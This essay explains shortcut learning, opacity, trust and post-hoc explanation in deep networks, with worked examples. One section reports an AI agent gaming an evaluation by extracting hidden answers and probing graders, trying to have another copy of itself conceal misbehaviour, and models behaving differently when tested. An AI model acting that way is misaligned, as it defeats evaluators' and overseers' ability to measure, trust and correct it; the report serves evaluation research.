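# Trust and explainability in deep networks: unintended strategies, explanations and objectives

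## What a test score shows about a trained network

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Developers choose the program's general form, and an automatic procedure then adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it produces the desired outputs. A large network has billions of weights, and the people who trained it generally cannot tell from them how it arrives at an answer. They judge it mostly by its test scores. Explainability researchers try to work out how networks reach their outputs, which test scores don't show. They hope people can then trust the right systems for the right purposes. How much people need such explanations depends on how much a test score establishes on its own.

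### Training and testing

Each unit in a network multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer. The weights start out random. The developer feeds in examples with known answers, and a loss function measures how far the network's output is from the right one. For sorting inputs into categories the usual loss is cross-entropy. On a single example it equals −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A p of 0.9 costs about 0.11, a p of 0.5 about 0.69 and a p of 0.1 about 2.30. A method called backpropagation, which is the chain rule of calculus applied layer by layer, gives the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. Each weight w then moves a small step downhill:

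w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training repeats this over many batches of examples.

Some tasks have no correct answers to compare the network's outputs with. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, for instance in a game, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The loss or reward that training optimises is called the training objective. Both kinds of objective measure only the network's outputs, so two strategies that produce the same outputs on the training data get the same loss, even if they would behave very differently on other data.

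To find out whether a network has learned anything beyond its training examples, developers split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. Both parts come from the same distribution, meaning that the same processes generated and selected the cases in each. Statisticians call such samples independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), so this is an i.i.d. test. A good score is evidence that the network will do well on further cases of the same sort. An out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test uses cases that differ systematically from the training data, such as scans from a hospital that contributed none of the training scans. A difference of this kind between training and use is called a distribution shift.

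### Four classes of decision rule

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain what each kind of test can rule out. They treat a trained network as a decision rule that maps inputs to outputs, and sort the possible rules into four classes, each a subset of the one before.

Their worked example is a network that has to tell a star from a moon. They made 4,000 training images of 200 by 200 pixels, half showing a star and half a moon. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter of the image, and the moons in the top left or bottom right.

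The widest class contains every possible rule, including those that fail even in training. For example, answering "star" whenever the image contains a white pixel fails because moons contain white pixels too. A smaller class within it contains the rules that classify the training images correctly. Some of these rules work only on those images. A list of the 4,000 images with their labels would score perfectly in training but couldn't classify a new picture. This is overfitting, which the i.i.d. test is designed to detect.

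The next class contains the rules that also pass the i.i.d. test. In the example, these include classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller than the stars) and by location. All three give the right answer on every image of the kind used in training, so no i.i.d. test, however large, can distinguish them. The innermost class is the intended rule, here shape, which still works when the position or size of the objects changes.

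| Rule | Training images | i.i.d. test | Objects moved | Objects resized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| List of the training images | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Location | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Number of white pixels | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Shape | passes | passes | passes | passes |

Geirhos and colleagues trained a standard fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images and easily handled new images of the same kind. When they placed the shapes at random over the whole canvas, accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance level. A network that classified shapes by location would be expected to score about the same, because a randomly placed star lands in one of the "star" quarters about half the time.

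An unintended strategy is a way of scoring well on the training task that the designers did not intend. A shortcut is an unintended strategy that passes i.i.d. tests but fails o.o.d. tests, usually because it relies on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer. People expect a network trained on the stars-and-moons data to classify by shape because they do so themselves, but nothing in the data marks location as the wrong cue. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a network's architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation procedure together determine which of the available rules it learns.

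The result depended on the network's architecture. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position, scored 100% both in training and on the moved objects. This one also averaged the filters' results over the whole image, which left it little information about where anything was. Its score doesn't show that it had learned shape, because moving an object does not change its size, and a rule that counts white pixels would also have scored 100%. An o.o.d. test rules out only the strategies that fail under its particular shift, so researchers can rule out a strategy only if they think of a shift that would break it.

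This toy example has three candidate rules that anyone can list, but nobody has such a list for a real task. The difficulty persists for the large general-purpose models of 2026. That year's International AI Safety Report, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world.

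### Clever Hans

Researchers often call being right for the wrong reasons the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that answered questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping its hoof. Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, showed the horse to audiences in Germany in the early 1900s. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran controlled tests, in which he mainly compared trials where the questioner knew the answer with trials where nobody present did.

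Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* (English edition, 1911) that the horse tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials when no one did. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 problems right. When they repeated the problems knowing the answers, he got 29 right. In tests with large blinders, he was correct 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not.

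The cue was a movement of the head. Questioners unknowingly leaned forward slightly after asking the question, which started the horse tapping, and gave a tiny upward jerk when the count reached the number they expected, which stopped him. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the cue on purpose. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14.

Von Osten's demonstrations correspond to an i.i.d. test. The questioner always knew the answer, so a thousand more successes would not have helped show whether Hans was doing arithmetic or watching the questioner's head. Pfungst's trials separated the right answer from the cue, as moving the stars and moons does. His controls could still fail. In one series on calendar dates, Hans got 4 of 14 right when the questioner didn't know the answers, but the horse's keeper was standing nearby and happened to know those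 four. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, concludes that in animal research, whoever knows the correct answer should not both ask the question and score the response. He wrote the article because, a century after Pfungst's trials, he kept reviewing studies that neglected this.

### Opacity, and what people want explained

Pfungst had to work from the outside, whereas a network's developers can inspect every weight. The stars-and-moons network has about 41 million weights in its first layer alone (40,000 pixels times 1,024 units), but none of them is labelled "location". *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) points out that a trained network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, yet its formula generally has no intelligible reading that would let a person grasp how the parts contribute to the output. Opacity is the difficulty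 of telling from a network's weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input) how it reaches its outputs.

A company may also refuse access to its model, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) counts as a separate source of opacity. Publishing the weights would solve that problem but not the difficulty just described. Students can understand the training procedure even though they cannot read the network it produces. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first course often write their own backpropagation code.

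Much of the literature starts from a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, quoted in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019). Humphreys calls a system opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything that matters for knowing how it works. Opacity in this sense can shrink as methods improve. He also defined a stronger, "essential" opacity, where the person could not possibly come to know all of this. Some philosophers consider deep networks essentially opaque, but the fact that nobody can read a network today supports only the weaker claim.

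People who ask for an explanation of a network may want any of three things, and providing one does not necessarily provide the others.

They may want to know why the network gave a particular output for a particular input. The usual tool is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training, for example by marking the pixels that most influenced the output. Suppose such a method marks the pixels of the star in one of the training images. Even if the marking is accurate, it fits all three rules, because those pixels show the star's shape, size and position.

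They may instead want to understand the whole model, which means knowing the rule it follows for all inputs, including untried ones. Someone who understood the stars-and-moons network this way could have predicted the fall to 51% without running the test. The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes levels of this kind of knowledge, and *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) applies them to deep networks. Algorithmic transparency is knowledge of the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs, and structural transparency is knowledge of how the weights implement those rules. Deep networks lack both. Creel's third level, runtime transparency, is knowledge of what happened on one actual run, so it is closer to explaining a single output.

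People may also want to know a system's learned objective, meaning what its behaviour is directed at. This matters most for systems that act over many steps. For example, a game-playing agent might earn a reward for reaching a star and train on levels where the star is always in the top right corner. It may learn to go to the star or to go to the corner, even though the reward is correct throughout. If the star moves and the agent still heads competently for the corner, researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Knowing which pixels prompted one of the agent's steps to the right would not show beforehand which objective it had learned. But an observer can sometimes know an objective without understanding the computation behind it, as a spectator can know that a chess program plays for checkmate without following its search.

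### Warranted trust

It is easy to get people to trust a system, but that trust is not always worth having. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) defines trust in terms of a contract, which is the specific thing the user trusts the model to do. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can fulfil it. A person trusts the model if they believe it is trustworthy in this sense and accept being vulnerable to its actions, so there is no trust without risk to the person.

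Trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it, meaning that the person's trust would change accordingly if the model became better or worse at keeping the contract. For example, a user might rely on a model because it has a polished interface. Good interfaces and good models often go together, since both cost money, but this user would trust the model just as much if its predictions got worse and the interface stayed the same. The trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model is excellent. This definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, secretly degrade or improve the model, and measure trust again.

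Jacovi and Miller distinguish two routes to warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how the model decides and finding that this matches good reasoning on the task. An explanation cannot provide it if the explanation is wrong about the model, however easy it is to follow, or if the user doesn't know what good reasoning on the task would be. Extrinsic trust comes from observed behaviour, as with a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses. It is trust in the evaluation, and it requires that the test cases resemble the cases the user will later meet, that the world does not change much in between, and that the measure captures the contract, meaning what the model is trusted to do.

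According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some recent models can distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Their test answers may therefore not represent how they behave in real use, even when the test questions are of the right kind.

The stars-and-moons network shows why the contract has to be explicit. A high i.i.d. score warrants trust if the contract is to sort images in which the shapes are positioned as they were in training, but not if it is to tell stars from moons wherever they appear, because the network then fails about half the time.

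## The argument that unintended strategies undermine confidence

The stars-and-moons network had a perfect i.i.d. score and then failed on half of the moved objects. The argument against relying on test scores generalises from cases like this one to deep networks as a class. It has four premises:

1. Several strategies fit the training data and pass the i.i.d. test about equally well.
2. Some of these strategies produce different outputs when the data shift.
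3. People use the network on data that have shifted in one of these ways.
4. The network is opaque, so nobody can tell from its weights which strategy it learned.

A high i.i.d. score alone therefore does not warrant confidence in the network's outputs under a distribution shift. Someone can accept this and still think that most networks have learned the intended rule, or that other evidence justifies relying on a particular network.

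### What the premises require

In one sense, it is trivially true that several strategies fit the data, since infinitely many functions agree on any finite set of examples. The argument needs the stronger claim that training has a real chance of ending at a bad strategy, because the alternatives would hardly matter if training nearly always ended at the intended one.

The intended and unintended strategies must also give different answers where people actually use the network. This happens only if the change in conditions breaks the cue that the network relies on. Moving the stars and moons, for example, made location an unreliable cue but not the number of white pixels. A change of hospital or camera may or may not break the network's cue.

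The ambiguity can arise even in a transparent model, but opacity prevents people from resolving it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the ambiguity with an epidemic model that has only two adjustable numbers: β, the rate at which the disease spreads, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day, yet at the peak about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first case and about 5% in the second. Epidemiologists can resolve the ambiguity because they know what the two numbers mean and can find out from patients how long the infection lasts. Nobody knows what most of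 the weights in a deep network mean, so there is no comparable fact to look up.

The argument requires only that nobody can read the network now, which is the weaker kind of opacity. Most responses are attempts either to make this premise false, by explaining the network or replacing it with one that people can read, or to find evidence beyond the i.i.d. score.

### A worked example

Suppose a network classifies scans and has learned either the intended rule or a shortcut. Both rules score 95% on i.i.d. cases. At a new hospital the intended rule still scores 95%, but the shortcut scores 60%. Suppose too that experience with similar networks puts the chance of the shortcut at 0.3. The expected accuracy at the new hospital is then

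0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.845

or 84.5%. This figure averages over the two possibilities. The network itself will score about 95% or about 60%.

More testing at the old hospital doesn't help determine whether the network uses the shortcut. By Bayes' rule, each test result multiplies the odds of the shortcut by the result's probability under the shortcut divided by its probability under the intended rule. Both strategies get 95% of i.i.d. cases right, so this ratio is 0.95/0.95 for a correct answer and 0.05/0.05 for an error. Both equal 1, so the chance of the shortcut is still 0.3 after ten thousand more i.i.d. cases.

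At the new hospital, a correct answer multiplies the odds by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, and an error multiplies them by 0.40/0.05, or 8. If the network gets 19 of 20 cases right there, the odds fall from 3/7 to

3/7 × (0.60/0.95)¹⁹ × 8 ≈ 0.00055

which is a probability of about 0.0006. If it gets only 16 right, the chance of the shortcut rises to about 0.53.

Real developers rarely have a complete list of candidate rules or know how each would perform at the new hospital, and they would also need evidence for the 0.3. The 20 cases are evidence only about that hospital, and a different cue might fail at a third hospital.

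However, the calculation uses only the number of correct answers. If the two rules make their errors on different cases, developers could tell them apart on old data by looking at which cases the network gets wrong, but they would have to suspect the cue and sort the cases by it.

### Equally accurate networks that behave differently

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks with about the same i.i.d. performance. To detect this, they train the same network repeatedly, changing only something arbitrary, usually the random seed, which determines, for example, the starting weights. They compare the resulting networks on i.i.d. tests and on stress tests, which measure how a particular change affects a network's performance.

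In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on a different large collection, and produced 30 copies by fine-tuning it (continuing its training on a new task). The stress tests included corrupted versions of the ImageNet test images and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar kinds of object in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

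| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies had almost the same accuracy on the standard test, but their accuracies were roughly twenty times as spread out on pixelated images. The small differences in standard accuracy did not reliably predict which copies would handle the corruptions best. The experiment shows that the seed affects how a network handles a shift, but accounts for only a small part of the failure. Accuracy on pixelated images fell by 56 points on average, while the copies typically differed from one another by a few points.

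Models with similar accuracy can also disagree about individual cases. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers on about 16% of the standard test images and 51% of the ObjectNet images. This matters to anyone who has to rely on a single output.

The same pattern appeared in networks for practical tasks. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. They also produced 100 copies of BERT, a language model of that period, to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the i.i.d. test. They then measured how closely each copy's tendency to link "she" or "he" with a profession followed the share of women in that profession. This correlation ranged from 0.26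 to 0.51. How strongly a copy relied on the gender shortcut therefore depended partly on the seed, and the test score barely reflected this difference.

### Shortcuts that raise the score

In the worked example, i.i.d. results favour neither rule, but in other cases they favour the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink doctors had used to mark lesions they considered cancerous. The doctors may have drawn on information that the photograph lacks, so a rule would have to use the ink to get the best possible i.i.d. score. In use, the classifier is supposed to help make the diagnosis, so the ink would not be there.

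*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) measured how much a cue of this kind can add to a score. It used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans as showing pneumonia, against 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A scan's source was therefore very informative about its label.

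A network trained on scans from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on scans from Indiana. The AUC is the chance that the network ranks a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia above a randomly chosen scan without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The network read Indiana's scans at least as well as the others. Its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on the NIH scans alone. It reached 0.931 only when the test mixed the two, because ranking Mount Sinai scans above NIH scans then raised the score. A trivial model that ignored the images and ranked each scan by its hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the mixed test. Here, sorting the i.i.d. cases by the suspected cue was enough to show that the headline score was misleading, without data from a new hospital.

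Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to recognise the hospital, and it correctly identified over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai scans. Geirhos and colleagues say the pneumonia classifier itself learned to do this, but the separate network's accuracy shows only that the images contained enough information to identify the hospital.

Zech and colleagues got better evidence about the pneumonia classifiers by varying how well a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and trained a classifier on each group. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every group, but the division of cases between the hospitals differed.

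| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | AUC on new scans from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the classifier scored on new scans from the same hospitals, but it did not improve on scans from Indiana. The classifiers trained on unequal pneumonia rates scored somewhat lower there than the one trained on equal rates, though this difference is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 scans with pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap. Networks trained at a single hospital did not show the shortcut, since they did about as well in Indiana as on new scans from their own hospital.

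The study also illustrates opacity. A network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency scans from its inpatient scans with 100% accuracy, and the two groups had different pneumonia rates. The researchers learned afterwards that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency scans were stored with their colours inverted. They noticed this by looking through the images. The pneumonia network had almost seven million weights, and in the researchers' view, the available methods for finding out what drove its predictions were inexact.

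Data from genetics can contain the same flaw. Some mutations in a tumour, called driver variants, help it grow, while others, called passenger variants, are by-products. Researchers train and test software to tell them apart, usually with driver variants from a small number of known cancer genes and passenger variants from thousands of other genes. A program can therefore do well by recognising the gene, without assessing what the mutation does.

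Raimondi, Passemiers and colleagues (2021), in *Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes*, wrote a dummy program that labels a variant a driver whenever its gene contains at least one known driver in the data. It had an AUC of 98.1, where 100 is perfect, while the best of eleven real tools reached 94.3. They then kept only the genes that contained both driver and non-driver variants, which left 4,093 variants in 153 genes. The dummy program fell to 50.0, the level of guessing, and the six tools designed for cancer lost between 8 and 28 points. The dummy program had the advantage of using the test data's own labels. Variants within the same gene may also be harder to tell apart, so the drops do not measure exactly how much each tool relied on the gene. These tools were machine-learning and statistical programs of several kinds, but a deep network trained on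 the same data could also learn to rely on the gene.

### Language models and cheating on tests

*Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) reviews shortcuts in fields from medical imaging to finance. It describes how large language models rely on the format of the prompt and on how often particular words occur, which can produce false answers when those patterns change. Language models that act as agents, carrying out a task over many steps by writing and running code, can also get a good score by exploiting the test itself.

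METR (2026), which evaluates advanced AI models, met this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test consisted of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR uses the results to calculate a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time.

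METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade its work.

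The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts. Counting them as failures, as METR usually does, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the informative long tasks then had no data. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

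This is another case of the first premise, since a model passes whether it solves the task or extracts the answer. A customer who wants new software has no hidden answer for the model to extract, so passing by extraction is no evidence that the model could do the customer's job. But the cheating doesn't quite fit the definition of a shortcut, because it exploits how the test is run, whereas a typical shortcut relies on a cue in the data. It also isn't a fixed rule, since METR believes the wording of the prompts and task instructions affects how often it occurs.

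METR could see more of how the model worked than the opacity premise suggests, because it could examine the model's actions and its raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. But any cheating that METR missed counts as a success, so even the figure of 11.3 hours depends on how well it detects cheating. OpenAI also reported incidents to METR, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR therefore warns that a future model with a much cleaner record might only have learned to avoid detection. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.

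### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted models' o.o.d. accuracy against their i.i.d. accuracy and found that the points usually fell near a line. If networks with equal i.i.d. scores often behaved very differently under shift, the points should have been widely scattered. They evaluated more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to modern deep networks, and varied the amount of training data, the length of training and other settings. They made a plot for each pair of data sets, with the axes rescaled to make a linear trend easier to see.

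The fit was often almost perfect. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for 219 models trained on ImageNet and tested on a newly collected version of it, and 0.984 for 162 models trained on satellite images and tested on images from later years. In these settings, the model with the better i.i.d. score was nearly always better after the shift too. This is a serious objection to the premise that equally good strategies behave differently in use.

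However, this result does not make the i.i.d. score sufficient evidence. The line is usually not the diagonal, so a model's o.o.d. accuracy can be well below its i.i.d. accuracy. Predicting o.o.d. accuracy from i.i.d. accuracy also requires that someone has already tested other models on the shifted data to find the line. The result is also compatible with the differences between ResNet-50 copies, because Miller and colleagues compared models across a wide range of accuracies. On a plot covering that range, a spread of a few points that stands out among nearly identical copies can be hard to see.

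Miller and colleagues found exceptions themselves. One was a data set of breast cancer tissue images, in which the o.o.d. images came from a hospital that supplied no training images. Models with 95% i.i.d. accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95% on the new hospital's images. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. This is close to the worked example, but with many possible outcomes instead of two.

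Later studies found cases where better i.i.d. performance goes with worse o.o.d. performance. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports this pattern on several data sets. Choosing the model with the best i.i.d. score then means missing the models that perform best under the shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identifies one way this can happen. If some training labels are wrong and the inputs contain many features irrelevant to the task, i.i.d. and o.o.d. accuracy can become negatively correlated. The paper proves a lower bound on the o.o.d. error of a simple linear classifier under such conditions.

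A strong overall trend between i.i.d. and o.o.d. accuracy can also hide failures on part of the data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard o.o.d. test sets for subsets on which models with higher i.i.d. accuracy did worse. Such a search will tend to find some subsets by chance, since any large test set includes a few images that good models happen to get wrong. But some of the subsets made up more than half of the test set, which is harder to attribute to chance. According to MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the researchers guarded against one version of this problem by setting apart the examples that models most often misclassified, so as not to mistake difficult cases for misleading cues. They also report that the images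 in the subsets share recognisable features.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that lines are so common because the o.o.d. test sets do not include the harmful kind of shift, in which a cue that helped in training becomes misleading.

Results on a related problem, predicting a model's o.o.d. accuracy, fit this explanation. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods for making such predictions and finds that they fail on data sets where a misleading cue is strongly correlated with the label, but not on groups of images without such a strong cue. These methods therefore work worst under the shifts that the argument is about.

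Accuracy on the line narrows the argument but does not refute it. An i.i.d. score is useful evidence about performance under a shift if other models' i.i.d. and shifted accuracies have already fallen along a line for that kind of shift. It is weak evidence when the shift may make a cue unreliable, and we cannot tell from the score which kind of shift a new hospital will involve.

### More varied data

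Another objection is that shortcuts come from poor data, and that larger and more varied training sets will remove them. Size alone does not help, because if the added examples contain the same cue, the shortcut works as well as before. Geirhos and colleagues point out that even very large data sets contain systematic biases. For instance, most photographs of cows show them on grass, so a network can learn to detect the grass.

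More varied training data can help if it breaks the link between the cue and the answer. When Zech and colleagues balanced the data so that both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the performance gap between the familiar hospitals and Indiana almost disappeared. But adding sources can also create a shortcut. Recognising Mount Sinai doesn't help a network trained only on Mount Sinai scans. It became useful when the researchers added scans from a hospital with far less pneumonia.

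*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested whether training a model on some misleading cues protects it against others. The study fine-tuned two image-and-text models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on examples covering a growing number of different misleading cues, then tested them on kinds of cue absent from that data. Accuracy on the new cues rose, which supports the objection, but accuracy on ordinary images fell. The models may have owed part of their earlier accuracy on ordinary images to shortcuts. If so, a developer who compared each model before and after fine-tuning by its accuracy on ordinary images would prefer the version that relies more on shortcuts.

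Larger training sets also left some of the variation. The copies of BiT were much more accurate than those of ResNet-50 on every stress test, but they still differed from one another far more on images with changed contrast than on the standard test. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet did not make i.i.d. accuracy on the breast cancer images a better predictor of accuracy at the new hospital. Training on strongly altered copies of the images reduced but did not eliminate the variation there.

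Collecting data from more places cannot remove a cue that is present in all of them. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and the tube is often visible on the X-ray. A network could learn to detect the tube, and it might do well at new hospitals because hospitals everywhere use such tubes. As Zech and colleagues point out, it could miss a collapsed lung in emergency patients who have not had a tube inserted yet.

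## Explaining a trained network's decisions afterwards

Developers can sort test cases by a cue, such as a chest tube, only if they already suspect it. Post-hoc explanations of a trained network's outputs can reveal cues they haven't thought of. Most of these explanations are attributions, which give each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, a share of the output. For images, researchers usually draw the shares as a heatmap, with the largest shares in the brightest colours.

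Experts can often recognise a bad cue on sight. A radiologist doesn't need statistics from a new hospital to know that a letter in the corner of an X-ray is not a sign of pneumonia. In *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Samek and Müller (2019) argue that in the extreme case an explanation can expose such a fault from a single test image, whereas accuracy tests need large data sets. In the earlier worked example, more i.i.d. results could not change the probability that the network used the shortcut, but an attribution for a single case could, provided the attribution method gives different results for the two rules.

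Post-hoc explanation also lets people keep an accurate model. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) points out that scientists in many fields have preferred linear models, whose weights they can read, even where these predict less well. A linear model gives each feature the same weight for every input, but a deep network may recognise one ship by its sails and another by its wheelhouse, so most methods explain one prediction at a time. If the explanations reveal a bad strategy, developers may be able to remove it and keep the rest of what the network has learned. These uses depend on faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed, which researchers have to test separately.

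### Removing parts of the input

Suppose a network estimates the probability that a chest X-ray shows cancer. One scan contains a lesion and, in the corner, a marker that one hospital puts on its scans. The developers edit the scan to produce versions with both, with each alone, and with neither.

| Version of the scan | Network's output |
|---|---|
| Neither marker nor lesion | 0.1 |
| Marker only | 0.6 |
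| Lesion only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

If doctors act on any output above 0.5, the network raises a false alarm when only the marker is present and misses the lesion when the marker is absent. With two features, both errors are visible in the table. A real image has thousands of pixels and too many combinations to list, so explanation methods summarise them.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model that imitates the network near one input. For an image, it works as follows:

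1. Divide the image into patches.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches blanked out.
3. Run every copy through the network and record the output.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which patches are present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.

The linear model is g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ, where zᵢ is 1 if patch i is present and 0 if it is blank. LIME chooses the weights w that minimise

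Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum is over the copies, f(z) is the network's output for a copy, and π(z) is that copy's similarity to the original. The fitted weights are the explanation, and the penalty Ω(g) keeps the number of patches in it small.

For the X-ray, ignoring the penalty and counting all four versions equally gives the marker a weight of 0.55 and the lesion 0.25. If the original scan instead counts 1, the versions with one part removed count 0.5 each and the version with neither counts 0.1, the weights are 0.58 and 0.28. The explanation therefore depends partly on how much each version counts, which has nothing to do with the network. LIME needs only the network's outputs, so it works on any classifier, but it is slow. Samek and Müller report that it takes several minutes to explain a single prediction by GoogLeNet, an image classifier.

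SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Start with none of the features, add them one at a time in some order, and note how much the output rises when each one arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

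The X-ray has two features, which can be added in two orders. The marker raises the output from 0.1 to 0.6 if it is added first and from 0.3 to 0.9 if it is added second. The lesion raises it from 0.1 to 0.3 if added first and from 0.6 to 0.9 if added second.

φ(marker) = ½ (0.6 − 0.1) + ½ (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.55

φ(lesion) = ½ (0.3 − 0.1) + ½ (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.25

The two values add up to 0.8, the difference between the output for the full scan and the output with neither feature. The marker accounts for more than two thirds of that difference. The marker's value would be about zero if the network followed the intended rule, so the calculation shows that this network uses the shortcut.

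Shapley values don't show how features combine. A second network with outputs of 0.1, 0.65, 0.35 and 0.9 would have the same Shapley values as the first. Its two features' effects add up, whereas in the first network the features have an extra effect of 0.1 when they occur together. Samek and Müller count this among the limits of heatmaps, which don't show whether features matter on their own or only in combination.

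Exact Shapley values also require the network's output for every subset of the features. An image divided into 20 patches has 1,048,576 subsets, so SHAP software usually estimates the values from a sample of subsets or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model. The developers must also choose a replacement for each feature they remove. If they paint a black box over the marker, the box itself may affect the network's output.

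### Using the network's gradients

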